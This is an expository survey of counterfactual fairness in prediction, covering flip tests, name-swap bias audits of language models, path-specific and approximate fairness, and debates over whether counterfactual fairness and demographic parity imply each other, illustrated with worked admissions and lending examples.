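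Averaging does work if the features change along with the attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) takes this approach, assuming that U is independent of A and that X and A together determine U. With Ŷ = X, the two predictions for the applicant from group 1 are 66 and 76, and their average is 71 in either group. Silva uses the same construction to show how a fair predictor gives credit for obstacles. Someone from group 0 with a score of 66 would have scored 56 in group 1, so their average is 61, 10 points less than that of the applicant from group 1 with the same score.

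Despite its name, *FlipTest* (2019) can change a person's other features as well as their group. It pairs each person with a counterpart in the other group, using the mapping that turns one group's distribution of features into the other's with the least total change. On the law school data, its results nearly matched those from causally generated counterfactuals, but this comparison used one dataset and an assumed causal model.

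### Name swaps in audits of language models

Audits of language models are usually flip tests, because an auditor can edit a résumé but cannot observe how its owner's life would have gone in another group. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the candidate's past jobs, schooling and skills the same. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama and DeepSeek, estimated a salary for every version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

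Besides different names and pronouns, the male versions contained adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic", in line with how people often describe men and women. When Keita and colleagues varied the two kinds of cue separately on 300 résumés and four models, the male wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, and the male name, honorific and pronouns raised it in four of them. Much of the gap therefore came from features that plausibly depend on gender, and swapping only the names would have left those features unchanged.

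Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested the effect of changing only the names. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, loan applicants and patients in medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first in a ranking had about as large an effect as any demographic difference they measured. Earlier audits conflict too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one in which hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names.

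These results measure how the response changes with the name when the rest of the file stays the same. They are imperfect even as flip tests because, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge, a name also suggests social class. A model could also pass a flip test while marking applicants down for the schools they attended or gaps in employment, even if group membership had caused both.

### Permitted and forbidden paths

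Holding some features fixed can be a deliberate choice. Kusner and colleagues discuss admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they tended to apply to more competitive courses. Someone who regards the choice of course as the applicant's own may accept a disparity that results from it, and object only if sex affects admission in some other way.

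Path-specific counterfactual fairness lets the analyst specify which causal paths from A to the prediction count as unfair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes how to compute the counterfactual by going through the variables in causal order and using a′ as the value of A along the unfair paths and the person's actual value a along all others. The prediction must have the same distribution as before the change to A. If every path is unfair, this is ordinary counterfactual fairness. If only the direct arrow from A to Ŷ is unfair, every feature keeps its actual value and the criterion reduces to the flip test.

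Tracking several paths requires nested counterfactuals, such as this one from *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018):

Ŷ(a′, X₁(a′, X₂(a)), X₂(a))

Let X₂ be the subjects a student chose, which we accept as fair, and let X₁ be a test score that depends on group and subjects. Then X₂(a) is the student's actual choice, and X₁(a′, X₂(a)) is the score the same student would have had in the other group after studying the same subjects. The predictor receives both values and the altered group a′.

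*PopResume* (2026) applies the idea to automated résumé screening. It separates a "business necessity" path, through education and work experience, from a "redlining" path, through name and address. It criticises audits that insert an attribute into existing résumés, because the inserted attribute has no causal connection to the rest of the résumé. Its dataset uses United States population statistics to keep the relationships between attributes and the rest of the résumé realistic.

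Whether a predictor counts as fair can depend on which causal paths are permitted. Suppose a screener does not see A, and belonging to group 1 lowers an applicant's rating by 4 points through education and 6 points through address. The difference is 10 points under ordinary counterfactual fairness, 6 under a path-specific version that permits the education path, and 0 under the flip test. Permitting the education path is contentious if discrimination affected who got a good education, and Kusner and colleagues say cases like this were their main motivation.

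An unobserved confounder can also make a path-specific effect impossible to compute from the data, as *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) shows. In such cases, *PC-Fairness* (2019) calculates upper and lower bounds on the effect instead.

### Approximate fairness under competing models

Experts may disagree about the causal model. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (*When Worlds Collide*, 2017) describe a university that wants to predict which students will graduate on time. One expert thinks race affects study hours only through the need to take a job, while another thinks race also affects them directly. A cautious university might want a predictor that is fair under both models.

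Exact fairness under several models at once is usually too strict a requirement. Suppose group membership changes the admission test score by 10 points in one model and by 11 in another. Fairness under the first requires f(x, 1) = f(x + 10, 0), and fairness under the second requires f(x, 1) = f(x + 11, 0). So f(x + 10, 0) = f(x + 11, 0) for every x, and if scores are whole numbers, everyone must get the same prediction.

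Russell and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance ε. When the causal model determines the counterfactual features exactly, a predictor is (ε, 0)-approximately counterfactually fair if, for every person and every other group,

|f(x_a, a) − f(x_a′, a′)| ≤ ε

(ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness allows for uncertainty about the counterfactual features. It requires that, given the person's file, the actual and counterfactual predictions differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting ε and δ to zero gives the stricter definition, which the two separate coin tosses would fail.

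A small tolerance can rescue a useful predictor. In the example, X + 10.5A is within half a point of exact fairness under both models. To find such predictors automatically, Russell and colleagues minimise the usual prediction loss plus a penalty for each causal model, averaged over people:

max{0, |f(x_a, a) − f(x_a′, a′)| − ε}

The penalty is zero while the difference stays within the tolerance and grows in proportion to any excess. A weight λ sets the penalty's importance relative to accuracy, and the smallest λ that achieves the required fairness is chosen. The result depends on the quality of the list of models, since nothing protects against an error that all of them share.

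### What a wrong causal graph does

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, work out the damage from a single misplaced arrow. They want to predict a person's salary Y from education X₁, type of car X₂ and race A. In the true model, race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the choice of car:

X₁ = A + U + ε₁

Y = X₁ + ε_Y

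X₂ = Y + ε₂

The ε terms are random errors. The linear predictor Ŷ = W₁X₁ + W₂X₂ + W_S A gives the sensitive attribute A a weight of W_S. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises education by 1, which raises salary by 1, which raises the car variable by 1. The prediction therefore changes by W₁ + W₂ + W_S, so the correct fairness penalty is |W₁ + W₂ + W_S|.

Now suppose the analyst reverses one arrow, believing that the car affects the salary. In the mistaken graph, no path leads from race to the car, so the car appears to be a non-descendant of A. The penalty becomes |W₁ + W_S|, which places no limit on W₂. The predictor Ŷ = X₂ therefore has a penalty of zero, although changing a person's race would change its output by 1. Training is likely to give the car some weight, because the car a person drives is a good predictor of what they earn. An analyst who relied on the lemma would also wrongly accept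 the car as a permitted input.

Ma and colleagues also consider a causal graph with a missing arrow. If only a tenth of the people in the data belong to group 1, the analyst may overlook the effect of race on education. Neither feature then seems to depend on race, and the penalty shrinks to |W_S|, which is what a flip test would measure. They propose a method that learns to generate counterfactuals from the data without a given graph. They concede that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model, and their method assumes, among other things, that nothing causes the sensitive attribute and that the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every group.

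Predictive accuracy may not reveal a mistake in the causal model. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) fitted two causal models to a dataset of German loan applicants, differing only in whether gender had a direct effect on credit risk. The models ranked 300 test applicants about equally well, with scores of 0.563 and 0.555 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a bank would have little basis for choosing between them by accuracy. Yet with the same approval threshold, one approved 24 percent of women and 83 percent of men, while the other approved 44 and 61 percent. Their decisions differed for 65 of the 300 applicants. Both models are poor predictors, and better ones might differ less.

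## When counterfactual fairness entails demographic parity

A counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if everything it depends on is independent of the sensitive attribute A. This condition is easy to forget because it holds in the admission test model, X = 70 − 10A + U, and in most textbook examples. Real data often violate it, for example because they cover only people who chose to apply.

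### The proof

Suppose Ŷ = g(U), where g is any function and the background variables U are independent of A. No descendant of A enters the predictor, so it is counterfactually fair. For every group a and every cut-off t,

P(Ŷ ≤ t | A = a) = P(g(U) ≤ t | A = a) = P(g(U) ≤ t)

The first equality substitutes the definition of Ŷ. The second uses independence, because knowing a person's group does not change the distribution of U and so does not change the distribution of g(U). The last expression does not contain a, so every group has the same distribution of predictions.

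Counterfactual fairness does not require U to be independent of group membership, because it compares each person with their own counterfactual in the other group, which has the same U. Demographic parity compares different people, so for counterfactual fairness to guarantee parity, the groups must also have the same distribution of U.

Some fair predictors use A and its descendants, as X + 10A does, and a similar proof covers them. Take the definition of counterfactual fairness and average both sides over the features of the people in group a:

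P(Ŷ_a = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | A = a)

The left side is the actual distribution of predictions in group a. The right side is the distribution the same people would have had as members of a′. If A is ignorable, meaning independent of the potential outcomes, the right side equals P(Ŷ_a′ = y | A = a′), which is the actual distribution in group a′, and parity follows. Without ignorability, we know only that group a's predictions would not change if its members belonged to a′, and the actual members of a′ may have a different distribution.

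### Three versions of the result

Kusner and colleagues give a version of this result as a lemma in an appendix to their 2017 paper. The lemma requires that the file determine the background variables the predictor uses, and that any observed variables it uses be independent of A given those background variables. The printed lemma omits the condition that the background variables are independent of A, although the preceding paragraph assumes it. Silva concedes that the appendix should have been clearer, since it was mainly about predictors that do not functionally depend on A and it confused this with statistical independence.

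The first condition matters because FairLearning reports an average of g(U) when U can't be determined exactly from the file. Suppose U follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and g(U) = U. In group 0, U can be calculated exactly from the file, but in group 1 the test score also contains random error with a standard deviation of 10. The best estimate of U in group 1 is then (score − 60)/2. The estimates average zero in both groups, so mean parity holds, but their standard deviations are 10 in group 0 and 7.1 in group 1. About 16 percent of group 0 and 8 percent of group 1 have an estimate above 10. The estimates the school would use therefore violate demographic parity, even though U satisfies it.

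Rosenblatt and Witter prove this result, their Theorem 5, by averaging over the features as above. They assume that the latent variables U are independent of the sensitive attributes A, because no arrows lead into U by definition and none lead into A in any causal model they know of. But two variables without incoming arrows can still be dependent in a selected sample. Rosenblatt and Witter later learned that Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, had shown the same implication several months earlier. Silva accepts Theorem 5 for a predictor built only from U in the simple admission test graph, but objects to equating this special case with counterfactual fairness.

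Rosenblatt and Witter also point out that the theorem provides a test, because a predictor that fails parity is not counterfactually fair. The test assumes that the background variables are independent of A. If they depend on A, a predictor that fails parity may still be counterfactually fair.

Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, prove that counterfactual fairness entails demographic parity for a particular causal graph, in which sex may affect an applicant's choice of department, and sex and department may both affect admission. The proof requires neither structural equations nor a way to recover U. It allows an unobserved factor, such as earlier training in mathematics, to influence both the choice of department and the admission decision. The implication still holds because this factor is independent of sex.

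In the autumn of 1973, Berkeley's graduate departments admitted about 44.2 percent of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6 percent of 4,321 female applicants. Under the assumptions of Bhadane and colleagues, this gap of 9.6 percentage points implies that admissions were not counterfactually fair. The gap does not show that any department favoured men, since sex could have affected admission only through applicants' choice of department. Bhadane and colleagues also assume no selection, but note that the data might violate this assumption because they cover only people who applied.

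### A fair predictor with a parity gap of 0.4

Suppose A is now an applicant's sex, with men as group 0 and women as group 1. Applicants come from two regions, and R is 1 for region 1 and 0 for the other. Sex does not cause region, but 80 percent of the male applicants and 40 percent of the female applicants come from region 1. The school uses region as the predictor, Ŷ = R, and makes an offer to everyone from region 1.

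This predictor is counterfactually fair. An applicant from region 1 would still come from region 1 had they been born the other sex, so the prediction would be 1 both times, and similarly for an applicant from the other region. But

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4

The association between sex and region can arise from who applies. Suppose half of all men and half of all women live in region 1. Among men, 8 percent of those in region 1 and 2 percent of those elsewhere apply. Among women, 4 percent of those in region 1 and 6 percent of those elsewhere apply. Five percent of each sex then apply, but 80 percent of male applicants and 40 percent of female applicants come from region 1, although sex and region are independent in the population. The proof fails at its second equality because R is not independent of A among the applicants. A less crude predictor, U + 5R, has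 the same problem. If U is independent of sex among the applicants, the average prediction is 2 points higher for men than for women.

Silva makes the general point with a graph in which the predictor uses variables that precede the sensitive attribute A and are associated with it. Unlike Silva, Fawkes and colleagues read the definition as requiring that the causes of a sensitive attribute also be treated as sensitive. That rule would exclude a mother's race but not region, which does not cause sex.

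### Selection into the data

Fawkes and colleagues argue that selection undermines ignorability in many of the datasets that fairness researchers use. Sex at birth is close to random, so in a whole population it behaves much like the treatment in a large randomised trial. But law school applicants are a selected group. Ignorability among them would mean that the men who applied, had they been born female, would have looked just like the women who applied. Many men who applied in the 1950s would not have gone to college if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades.

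In the earlier case, only people who score at least 60 on the admission test apply. Suppose U is spread evenly from −20 to 20 in both groups.

| | Group 0 applicants | Group 1 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 60 to 90, average 75 | 60 to 80, average 70 |
| U | −10 to 20, average 5 | 0 to 20, average 10 |

The predictor Ŷ = U is counterfactually fair, but its average is 5 in group 0 and 10 in group 1. Applicants from group 1 had to overcome a 10-point disadvantage to reach 60, so they are stronger on average.

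An analyst who sees only the applicants, and assumes that U is independent of A among them, will get the counterfactuals wrong. Under this assumption, the applicants from group 1 would have scored 75 on average in group 0, because that is what group 0's applicants actually scored. The true figure is 80. Fawkes and colleagues describe a similar case, where some applicants have a disability that halves the time they can study. Someone who qualifies anyway is probably exceptional, but the fitted model treats them as an average applicant without the disability.

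Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can still rank the disabled applicant above a non-disabled one with the same score. Both are right about the example above, where the fitted model gives an applicant from group 1 credit for an obstacle, but on average only 5 points instead of 10.

Fawkes and colleagues show that if a causal model makes its background variables independent of each other and of A, every predictor that is fair under the model satisfies parity on the data to which the model was fitted, even if the model's counterfactuals are wrong. They also show that predictors that are fair under the true model are guaranteed to satisfy parity if and only if the potential outcomes are independent of A among the people selected. So an analyst who fits the usual kind of model to a selected sample may get a predictor that satisfies parity but is not counterfactually fair under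 the true model.

A census or a simple random sample preserves ignorability. Other kinds of selection preserve it only if they satisfy an exact balance. Let S = 1 mean that a person is in the data, and S_a that the person would be in the data had their group been a. For every x and every pair of groups, we need

P(S_a = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S_a′ = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

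Each side is a person's chance of selection divided by the average chance in the relevant group. The condition fails for the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 United States census and includes everyone who meets certain rules, such as working at least some hours and earning more than $100 a year. Fawkes and colleagues calculate that women's overall chance of inclusion is 0.475 times men's. A woman who meets the rules is certain to be included, so for the two sides to be equal, her chance of inclusion as a man would have to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1. No probability can exceed 1, so no causal model with independent background variables can have the right counterfactuals for this dataset. A dataset that doesn't require a probability above 1 may still violate the condition.

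For race, Fawkes and colleagues are unwilling to assume ignorability even in the whole population. A child's race is associated from birth with the parents' education, income and neighbourhood. People disagree about whether these circumstances are part of race or only associated with it. On the second view, they are like region in the example above, and a predictor that uses them could be counterfactually fair without satisfying parity.

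### Permitted paths

Path-specific counterfactual fairness allows some effects of A to reach the prediction, so it does not entail parity even when A is ignorable. Suppose one department admits 60 percent of its applicants and another admits 20 percent, regardless of sex. Three quarters of the men apply to the first department and three quarters of the women to the second. The overall admission rates are then 50 percent for men and 30 percent for women. If we regard the choice of department as the applicant's own, the process satisfies path-specific fairness, even though the admission rates differ by 20 percentage points. It violates ordinary counterfactual fairness, because some women would have chosen the first department had they been men.

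Bhadane and colleagues show that, without unobserved confounding, a statistical test can reject path-specific fairness only if it finds that admission depends on sex within a department. The statisticians who first analysed the Berkeley figures found no significant difference of this kind. The Berkeley data therefore violate demographic parity but are consistent with path-specific fairness.

The test becomes much weaker if an unobserved factor may affect both the choice of department and admission. Bhadane and colleagues show that the data can then rule out path-specific fairness only by violating one of a set of inequalities, such as

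P(admitted, department d | man) + P(rejected, department d | woman) ≤ 1

The left side can exceed 1 only if the shares of men and of women who apply to department d add up to more than 1. In a university with 101 departments, as Berkeley had, even blatant favouritism in a small department would not push the left side above 1.

Selection is also a problem for path-specific effects, because the standard methods for computing them assume independent background variables. Fawkes and colleagues point out that the Adult dataset, which two earlier papers on path-specific fairness used in experiments, violates this assumption.

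### Other criteria that counterfactual fairness can entail

When counterfactual fairness does not entail parity, it may entail a different group criterion. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) determine which one from how bias entered the data. Besides parity, they consider equalized odds and calibration. Equalized odds, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, requires the same distribution of predictions in each group among people with the same outcome. Calibration, in the form Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, requires the outcome to be equally common in each group among people with the same prediction.

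Their three contexts differ in how A comes to be associated with Y:

- **Measurement error.** Race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one. The features that race does not affect remain independent of race, so a fair predictor satisfies parity.
- **Selection on the label.** A hospital has laboratory results only for people who were tested, and both illness and wealth make a test more likely. Among those tested, illness and wealth are associated. A feature that wealth does not affect is related to wealth only through illness, so a fair predictor satisfies equalized odds.
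- **Selection on the predictors.** A bank has data only on its own customers, and both their finances and their group influenced whether they chose the bank. Among customers, finances and group are associated, but group gives no further information about repayment once the finances are known. The corresponding criterion is calibration.

Anthis and Veitch tested this on the Adult dataset. They randomly assigned people to two simulated groups, changed the recorded race of most people in one group so that group membership affected a feature, and then introduced each kind of bias. The table shows the differences between the groups for a counterfactually fair predictor.

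| Source of bias | Parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, the predicted criterion holds almost exactly and the others fail. Under both kinds of selection, the fair predictor has a parity gap of 13 or 14 percentage points.

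The theory makes strong assumptions. Within each group, the features that A affects must add no information about the outcome to what the unaffected features contain. No two causal effects may cancel exactly, which rules out predictors like X + 10A. Anthis and Veitch also state the result for calibration too broadly. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose finances are above some level. Of the approved customers in group 0, 80 percent have a 50 percent chance of repaying and 20 percent have a 90 percent chance, while in group 1 the shares are reversed. The approved customers then repay at rates of 58 and 82 percent, although the decision depends only on finances, which group membership does not affect. Calibration follows if the prediction keeps all the information about repayment that the finances contain, but a yes-or-no decision usually loses some of it.

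### Parity at each level of ability

Generali Lince and colleagues find a form of parity equivalent to counterfactual fairness under a modified definition of the counterfactual. A student has a latent ability V, independent of A. The features X, such as homework marks, depend on V, A and random noise. The key assumption is that X and A together determine V exactly, so that V = ψ(X, A) for a known function ψ.

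The modification concerns the noise. In Pearl's procedure, a student whose homework suffered because of a distracting neighbour has the same neighbour in the counterfactual world. Generali Lince and colleagues keep the student's ability but draw the noise afresh, in both the actual and the counterfactual group. Their Proposition 1 states that a predictor is then counterfactually fair if and only if, for every ability v, every cut-off t and every pair of groups,

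P(Ŷ ≤ t | V = v, A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | V = v, A = a′)

The proof follows the three steps of counterfactual inference. The abduction step gives the student's ability v. The action step sets the group to a′ and draws new features from the distribution for people in a′ with ability v. The counterfactual prediction therefore has the same distribution as predictions for actual members of a′ with ability v. Setting the group to a gives the corresponding distribution for a, and counterfactual fairness requires the two distributions to be equal.

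Redrawing the noise makes the criterion weaker for individuals. Under Pearl's procedure, a student's prediction must stay the same when only the group changes. If the noise is redrawn, the prediction may change because of luck, as long as luck has the same distribution in both groups.

Parity at each ability level gives overall parity by averaging. A group's overall distribution of predictions is the average of its distributions at each ability, weighted by how common each ability is in the group:

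P(Ŷ ≤ t | A = a) = ∫ P(Ŷ ≤ t | V = v, A = a) dP(v | A = a)

Under conditional parity, the first factor inside the integral is the same in every group, and because V and A are independent, so are the weights. The left side is therefore the same in every group.

The reverse does not hold, because differences at each ability level can cancel in the average. Suppose half of each group has high ability and half has low ability. In group 0, the school makes offers to 70 percent of the high-ability students and 30 percent of the low-ability students. In group 1, it makes offers to 30 percent of the high-ability students and 70 percent of the low-ability students. Both groups have an overall offer rate of 50 percent, but at each ability level their rates differ by 40 percentage points.

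### Correcting scores at each ability level

Under this definition, the most accurate fair predictor has a closed form. It applies the barycentre form of quantile mapping at each ability level. If ȳ is the best possible prediction without a fairness constraint, p_s is the share of people in group s, and F_{a,v} is the cumulative distribution function of these predictions in group a at ability v, the fair prediction is

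ŷ = Σ_s p_s F_{s,v}⁻¹(F_{a,v}(ȳ))

Each student is now ranked among people in the same group with the same ability. The formula minimises mean squared error if the predictions are bounded and their distribution in each group at each ability level has no jumps.

Ability is continuous, so hardly any two students in a dataset share exactly the same value. Generali Lince and colleagues therefore use an approximate method:

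1. Rescale ability to run from 0 to 1 and divide the range into L equal intervals.
2. Sort a calibration sample into cells, one for each combination of interval and group, and compute the existing predictor's scores.
3. Split each cell in half at random. Use one half to estimate the quantile function and the other to estimate the cumulative distribution function.
4. For a new student, find the interval that contains their ability and apply the formula with that interval's estimates.

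A small L gives wide intervals that group together students of different ability, which causes an error of order 1/L. A large L leaves few students in each interval, which causes an error of order √(L/n), where n is the calibration sample size. The two errors balance when L grows like n^(1/3), and both then shrink like n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data. The proof assumes that the distribution of scores changes smoothly with ability. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate in the worst case.

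The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. The remaining unfairness is the average squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the groups' distributions and their barycentre at each ability, which is at most M² for scores between −M and M. The paper bounds it by 40M²(cK log 2K)^(1/3) × (log n / n)^(1/3) for K groups and sample size n, where c limits how fast the score distributions change with ability. With two groups and c = 1, this bound falls below M² only when n exceeds about 2.6 million. The method may still work well on smaller samples, but experiments would have to show this.

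In a synthetic experiment, Generali Lince and colleagues made the feature X rise with ability V in group 1 (X = V + noise) and fall with ability in group 0 (X = −V + noise). The outcome was almost equal to X. Quantile mapping for overall parity matches the highest scorers in group 1, who tend to have high ability, with the highest scorers in group 0, who tend to have low ability. It eliminated the overall gap but left a quarter of the original unfairness within ability levels. Mapping within ability levels eliminated both. The error of this second method was 101 times that of the unconstrained predictor, compared with 85 times for overall parity and 111 times for a predictor that used only ability. The multiples are large because the unconstrained predictor was almost perfect.

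The second experiment used the law school data, with Black and White students as the groups. The table shows each method's results divided by those of an unconstrained regression. The "Ability only" predictor uses only the inferred latent variable, ability. The methods in the first three rows infer ability with the Level 2 causal model of Kusner and colleagues, and those in the last three use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns latent variables from the data.

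| Source of ability | Method | Prediction error | Unfairness within ability levels | Overall parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Ability only | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Causal model | Overall parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| Causal model | Parity within ability levels | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Autoencoder | Ability only | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | Overall parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
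| Autoencoder | Parity within ability levels | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

With the causal model, mapping within ability levels was about as accurate as mapping for overall parity and left a tenth as much unfairness within those levels. With the autoencoder, mapping within ability levels left 77 percent of the overall parity gap. It would have removed nearly all of that gap if the inferred ability had been independent of race, so the autoencoder's "ability" most likely still depended on race. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias can persist in this case, and present the low error and low conditional unfairness in the last row as evidence that their method is stable. A school that looked only at those two figures would miss that most of the original difference between Black and White students' predictions remained.

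## Why demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness

Demographic parity does not constrain how one person's prediction would change if that person belonged to another group. A predictor can therefore satisfy parity exactly even if almost everyone's prediction would change with their group membership.

### Reversing the ranks in one group

Return to the admission test model, X = 70 − 10A + U, where U has the same distribution in both groups. Let R be an applicant's rank within their own group, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and suppose the school uses this predictor:

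Ŷ = R in group 0, and Ŷ = 1 − R in group 1

The ranks in each group are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and so are the reversed ranks, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity. But in this model, belonging to group 1 subtracts the same 10 points from everyone, so a person has the same rank in either group. Someone at rank 0.9 gets a prediction of 0.9 in group 0 and 0.1 in group 1. Only someone at rank 0.5 gets the same prediction in both.

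Moving a person from group 0 to group 1 changes their prediction by 1 − 2R. The prediction falls for the top half of applicants and rises for the bottom half, and the average change is zero. An experimenter who could assign group membership at random would find the same distribution of predictions in both groups and might conclude that membership had no effect. Kusner and colleagues reject criteria based on average effects for this reason. They add that anyone who denies that effects cancel in this way in a particular case is implicitly making a counterfactual claim.

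### Theorem 4 and the word "basically"

Rosenblatt and Witter nevertheless argue that a predictor satisfying parity needs only a trivial modification to become counterfactually fair. Their Theorem 4 starts with any predictor Ŷ′(x, a) that satisfies parity and makes two definitions:

1. The latent variable is the existing prediction: u = Ŷ′(x, a).
2. The new predictor returns the latent variable: Ŷ(u) = u.

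Because Ŷ′ satisfies parity, u is independent of group membership, as the paper requires of a latent variable. The new predictor does not use A, so changing A while holding u fixed does not change the prediction, which completes the proof.

These definitions leave every applicant's prediction unchanged but also treat it as a background variable, u. For the reversed-rank predictor, u is R in group 0 and 1 − R in group 1. Holding u fixed therefore pairs an applicant at rank 0.9 in group 0 with an applicant at rank 0.1 in group 1. The predictor is counterfactually fair only if the best scorers in one group would have been the worst scorers in the other.

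The proof does not say how the latent variable and group membership produce the test score, but one can write a causal model that fills this gap. Let U be independent of A and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let

X = F₀⁻¹(U) in group 0, and X = F₁⁻¹(1 − U) in group 1

This model reproduces the distribution of scores in each group, and the reversed-rank predictor is counterfactually fair under it. We can build a similar model for any predictor that satisfies parity by matching members of the two groups who receive the same prediction and treating each as the other's counterfactual. So Theorem 4 is correct if it means that some causal model fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually fair.

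Rosenblatt and Witter are fairly open about this reading. They write that they start with only a predictor and can build a causal model of their choice, whereas *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* shows that parity does not suffice once the causal model is specified. In their conclusion, they call the two definitions "basically equivalent" when considered across an entire population. But a school that wants to treat its applicants fairly needs a model of how group membership affected those applicants, rather than one chosen to make the predictor look fair.

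Silva calls the mistake reification, meaning that the proof treats a mathematical construct as if it were a real latent cause. Silva also finds the sense of "basically" unclear. Since the old and new predictors are identical, the theorem would make every predictor that satisfies parity fair already, whether or not its designer imagines a latent variable. In reply, Silva points out that an adversary can do the opposite: take a predictor that satisfies parity and choose a causal model that fits the data but makes the predictor unfair. (A predictor that gives everyone the same prediction is an exception.)

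Rosenblatt and Witter's paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023, and Silva's reply followed in 2024. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions* (2025) still cites the equivalence as a proven result, and concludes that counterfactual fairness fails the same requirements as parity.

### Silva's counterexample

Reversing the ranks is an odd thing for a school to do. Silva shows that a much more natural predictor has the same problem. The school standardises each test score within the applicant's group:

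Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A

Here μ_A and σ_A are the average and standard deviation of scores in the applicant's group. If scores are normally distributed in each group, the standardised scores have the same standard normal distribution in both, so parity holds.

Silva gives each person two background variables, one for each group:

X₀ = μ₀ + U₀, and X₁ = μ₁ + U₁

The potential scores X₀ and X₁ are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and A is ignorable. ρ measures how closely a person's score in one group is related to the score they would have had in the other.

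Let Z₀ and Z₁ be the standardised versions of X₀ and X₁. They have a standard normal distribution and correlation ρ, so we can write

Z₁ = ρZ₀ + √(1 − ρ²) W

where W is a standard normal variable independent of Z₀. To check this, the variance of the right side is ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, and its correlation with Z₀ is ρ.

Now take an applicant from group 0 with a standardised score of z. Their file tells us that Z₀ = z. Because A is ignorable, knowing that they belong to group 0 tells us nothing more about Z₁. Substituting z into the equation gives the distribution of their counterfactual prediction:

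Z₁ | Z₀ = z ~ N(ρz, 1 − ρ²)

The actual prediction is z with certainty. Counterfactual fairness requires the counterfactual prediction to be z with certainty too, for every z, and this happens only if ρ = 1. (Silva's printed special case gives a counterfactual average of ρx when both groups have an average of 1. That formula needs averages of 0, which standardising provides.)

Suppose the average test score is 70 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. An applicant from group 0 scored 85, so z = 1.5. The table shows what would have happened if the same applicant had been in group 1.

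| ρ | Counterfactual test score | Counterfactual prediction | Chance that the prediction is at least 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exactly 75 | Exactly 1.5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | Average 67.5, standard deviation 8.7 | N(0.75, 0.75) | 19% |
| 0 | Average 60, standard deviation 10 | N(0, 1) | 7% |

With ρ = 0, the applicant's excellent score in group 0 gives no information about how they would have done in group 1. With ρ = −1, the counterfactual prediction would be exactly −1.5. The reversed-rank predictor is then counterfactually fair, and the standardised score is maximally unfair.

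The actual and counterfactual predictions can differ substantially even when the correlation ρ is high. Their root mean squared difference across all applicants is √(2(1 − ρ)) standard deviations. At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.45 standard deviations, or 4.5 points on the test, so the predictor is close to counterfactually fair only when ρ is very near 1.

### Why no data reveal the correlation

Each applicant has a test score from only one group. Under ignorability, the school can estimate the average and standard deviation of X₀ from the scores in group 0, and those of X₁ from the scores in group 1. To estimate ρ, it would need both X₀ and X₁ for the same person. Testing more applicants or retesting the same ones does not help, because every test takes place in the person's actual group.

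An experiment would have the same limitation, since random assignment would still show only X₀ for some people and only X₁ for the rest. In Silva's example, the equation X = A + ε has one error term whatever value A takes, while the more general X = A + ε_A has a separate error term for each value of A, all with the same distribution. No experiment can distinguish the two equations, although they imply different things about what would have happened to each person.

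Researchers call assumptions about ρ "cross-world" because they relate outcomes that never occur together. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) avoids these assumptions by generating only the overall distribution for each value of an attribute. It explicitly does not claim that a generated case matches a particular person.

The data do limit the answer. Suppose a school makes offers to 30 percent of each group, so its decisions satisfy parity. The share of people who would get an offer whichever group they were in could be anywhere from 0 to 30 percent, so the share whose decision depends on their group could be anywhere from 0 to 60 percent. The decisions are counterfactually fair if that second share is 0 percent, but if it is 60 percent, every successful applicant would have been rejected in the other group.

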